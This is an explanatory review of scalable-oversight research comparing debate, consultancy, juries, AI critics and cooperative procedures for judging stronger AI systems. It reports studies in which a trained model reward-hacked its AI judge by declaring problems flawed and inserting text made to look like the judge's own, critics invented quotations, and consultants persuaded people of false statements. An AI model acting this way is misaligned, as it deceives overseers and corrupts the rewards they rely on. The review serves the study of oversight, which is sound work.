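A judge would be right half the time by believing every consultant or by believing none. Questioning helps only to the extent that it makes true answers more convincing than false ones. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 74% of the time, which means they believed consultants arguing for the right answer 48 percentage points more often than those arguing for the wrong one.

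A debate always includes someone with a reason to present the evidence for the right answer, but nobody has that reason when a consultant defends a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues note that many mistakes in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. For example, a judge who asks why a character left home could get a genuine quotation from the wrong scene and not know that a better one exists.

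Michael and colleagues also compared human advocates with less skilled AI ones, and found evidence that greater skill raised accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy. If this pattern continued, a much stronger reasoner would be even harder to check by questioning it without an opposing advocate. But a comparison between two kinds of advocate is weak evidence of a trend, especially since people and language models differ in more than skill.

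Consultancy may also seem an unfairly harsh test, because developers don't release AI systems that are deliberately wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI instead defends whichever answer it thinks is right. A judge can then do well just by believing the AI, so it's harder to tell whether the questions helped.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. This looked like good evidence that ordinary questioning works.

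*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler explanation for part of the result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions, and the assistant is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person would score 55% by guessing the rest, but 82% by accepting the assistant's answers to them. That is higher than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't checked any of the assistant's answers and accepts all of its mistakes on the questions they don't know.

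The transcripts fit this explanation for MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. They may have talked for longer about harder questions, so this doesn't show that asking questions made their answers worse. The explanation also doesn't fit QuALITY, the experiment's other task, because few people would already know the answers to questions about an unfamiliar story. On that task, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a conversation and its accuracy.

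They then tried to make questioning work. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who chatted with it were right only 69%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. For each question, they saw its answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check whether its argument was sound.

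People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After about 1,700 hours of research in total, neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer.

The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that an answer is right when the search was unlikely to find one. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists about GPT-4's lists of suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly. The specialists thought only 39% of the suggestions would steer a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those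 GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A newer model could probably write better questions, but a model that hasn't detected an error in its answer may not suggest the question that would expose it.

### Debate and consultancy without hidden text

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on subjects most people know little about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for research into these flights and concluded that they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

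Participants first said what they generally believed about the topic, such as whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist, and roughly half were wrong. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a debate or a consultancy, they chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

Judges in the debate condition read finished transcripts, while those in the consultancy condition appear to have asked their own questions, since Carro and colleagues describe the judge as questioning the consultant and ran these sessions on the same platform as the study's live chats.

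| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | 53 → 57 |

Only the improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant. It seems to be real, because 19 of the 23 people who changed their answer switched to the true statement. Since 54 of the 92 people started out wrong, random switching would have produced about 13 or 14 corrections among those 23.

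But guessing on a two-way choice gives 50%, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, which made improvement easier. People who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement after reading a debate in which one side argued for the true one.

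People in the consultancy changed their minds more often, but slightly more of the changes made them wrong than right. If half the consultants defended true statements, the final accuracy of 48.75% means that consultants were about as convincing when they defended false statements as when they defended true ones. People's confidence nevertheless rose by 16 points, more than after a debate, so a client could feel reassured by a conversation like this without learning anything about the bridge.

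The comparison is imperfect. Debate judges read arguments from two advocates, so they saw about twice as much AI-written text, and consultancy judges started ten points higher, which left them less room to improve. The final accuracies differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. The results also don't separate people who asked good questions from people who asked poor ones.

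Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. In their test, participants might read about the ban on supersonic flights and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance. This is hard to compare with the 50.6% they scored beforehand, because the earlier score was on a different question.

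The debates were probably easier to judge than debates with a strategic liar would be. The false side had to defend a statement it had not chosen and stay consistent with the false general belief, so in the example it had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed while its opponent talked about Concorde. A reasoner that could choose its own lies would avoid lies that many people can recognise. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested average claims and not the worst ones. No specialist checked their statements, and some are disputable. For example, they count the statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs as true, but that depends on what counts as an organ.

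### Juries that vote and juries that talk

Carro and colleagues also tested Voudouris's proposed remedy for judges' blind spots. They grouped judgements they had already collected into 72 artificial juries of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

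That 65.3% was the best result for human judges in the study, but weighting the votes changed the outcome for the better in a net total of only two juries. Most of the improvement also came from the debates. In the experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 58.6% of the time after reading a debate. If three such people judge independently, the chance that at least two of them are right is

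0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 = 62.8%,

which is almost exactly what the juries achieved. Voting did what the theory predicts for independent mistakes, but a jury of three can't do much for judges who are barely better than chance. Where most of a jury's members had begun with the false general belief, the majority was still wrong in 58% of cases.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to ignore. Of the human judgements that Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, 61% were right after a debate. This rose to 75% among judgements with a confidence of at least 85, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. An overseer could send the doubtful cases to a better judge, if one is available.

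Discussing a debate after reading it did not significantly improve people's accuracy. When people talked in groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people talked with two AI models instead, their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%.

Among AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on the panel's makeup. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly during discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven that mixed personas and models from different companies, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in the minority often gave in even when they were right. Panels of seven did no better overall than panels of three. These results are a little artificial because the experimenters told many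 of the judges to hold false beliefs.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Developers increasingly use AI judges to train other models. The judge labels each answer as right or wrong, and the label becomes the reward. If a weak judge labels wrong answers as right, the stronger model learns to produce more of them.

Debate doesn't reliably make AI judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite a significant change) and Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The more capable models could already answer most of the questions, so a debate gave them little new information.

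In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a second model helps. A proposer wrote a solution and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Neither model had to defend an answer it judged false. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by approving everything.

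| Task | Debaters, and share of problems they solve alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
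| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The critic helped in the pairs where it was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its criticisms instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good, and judges checked the solutions much less often when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs can't establish a general rule, but these two conditions make sense for human judges too. A second engineer doesn't help a client if the engineer is no better than the client at finding mistakes, or if the client never looks into the engineer's objections.

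Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. One independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions between rounds also had no significant effect, which Elasky and colleagues say matches what Khan and colleagues found. These judges were AI models, and people might ask better questions, but the consultancy results with people give little reason to expect that.

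### When cooperation beats debate

In a debate, each side has to keep arguing even after hearing a good reason to change its mind. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure in which two AI experts look for the "crux", the specific point that explains why they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker AI model then gives the verdict. On 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where exactly one expert had started with the right answer, judges were right 62.1% of the time after this procedure, 49.2% after a debate, and 57.0% after seeing two independent explanations.

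This result is better than debate's, but the judge contributed almost nothing to it. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and in the cases where Jiang and colleagues counted the verdicts, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The more accurate expert in each pair had started with the right answer 64.6% of the time, so a judge who knew which expert was better could have scored higher by ignoring the discussion. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than cooperation.

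Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are trying to find the truth, in which case cooperation is a sensible way to combine what they know. But two dishonest experts, or two honest ones with the same blind spot, could agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would almost certainly accept it.

### Training a model to convince a judge

The debaters in these experiments mostly followed instructions, whereas a model in training gets thousands of chances to learn what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

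When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to cheat by declaring problems flawed, writing in an authoritative tone and inserting text that looked as if the judge had written it. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions included such text. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned points when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This stability matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

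The critics were not especially honest. In early tests without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer and longer until it won on almost every problem, whether it was right or wrong. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics often invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think the critic would normally learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

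In a further test, they used the true answers to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. They rewarded another critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and it improved only slowly. Debate rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and this result suggests that a reasoner can know the truth and still have trouble getting a weak judge to accept it.

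### As the gap widens

Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They rated AI models by their Elo scores, the system that chess uses to rank players, and had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They considered chains of oversight too, in which each model that passes inspection helps to inspect a stronger one. With a gap of 400 points, which in chess means that the stronger player scores about 91%, oversight succeeded at these rates:

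| Game | Success rate of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

All four rates fell further as the gap grew. Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed almost half the time. The low rate for backdoors fits the theory about single hidden flaws. The overseers were AI models playing specific games, so these rates are not estimates of how often people would succeed against a system of similar relative strength.

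More capable systems may also be more persuasive. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that larger and more capable Claude models are more persuasive. People can be persuaded by a reason because it is good, but a persuasive reasoner can argue convincingly for either side of a question. In their consultancies, the AI defended whichever statement the experimenters gave it, and how convinced people felt afterwards poorly predicted whether they were right.
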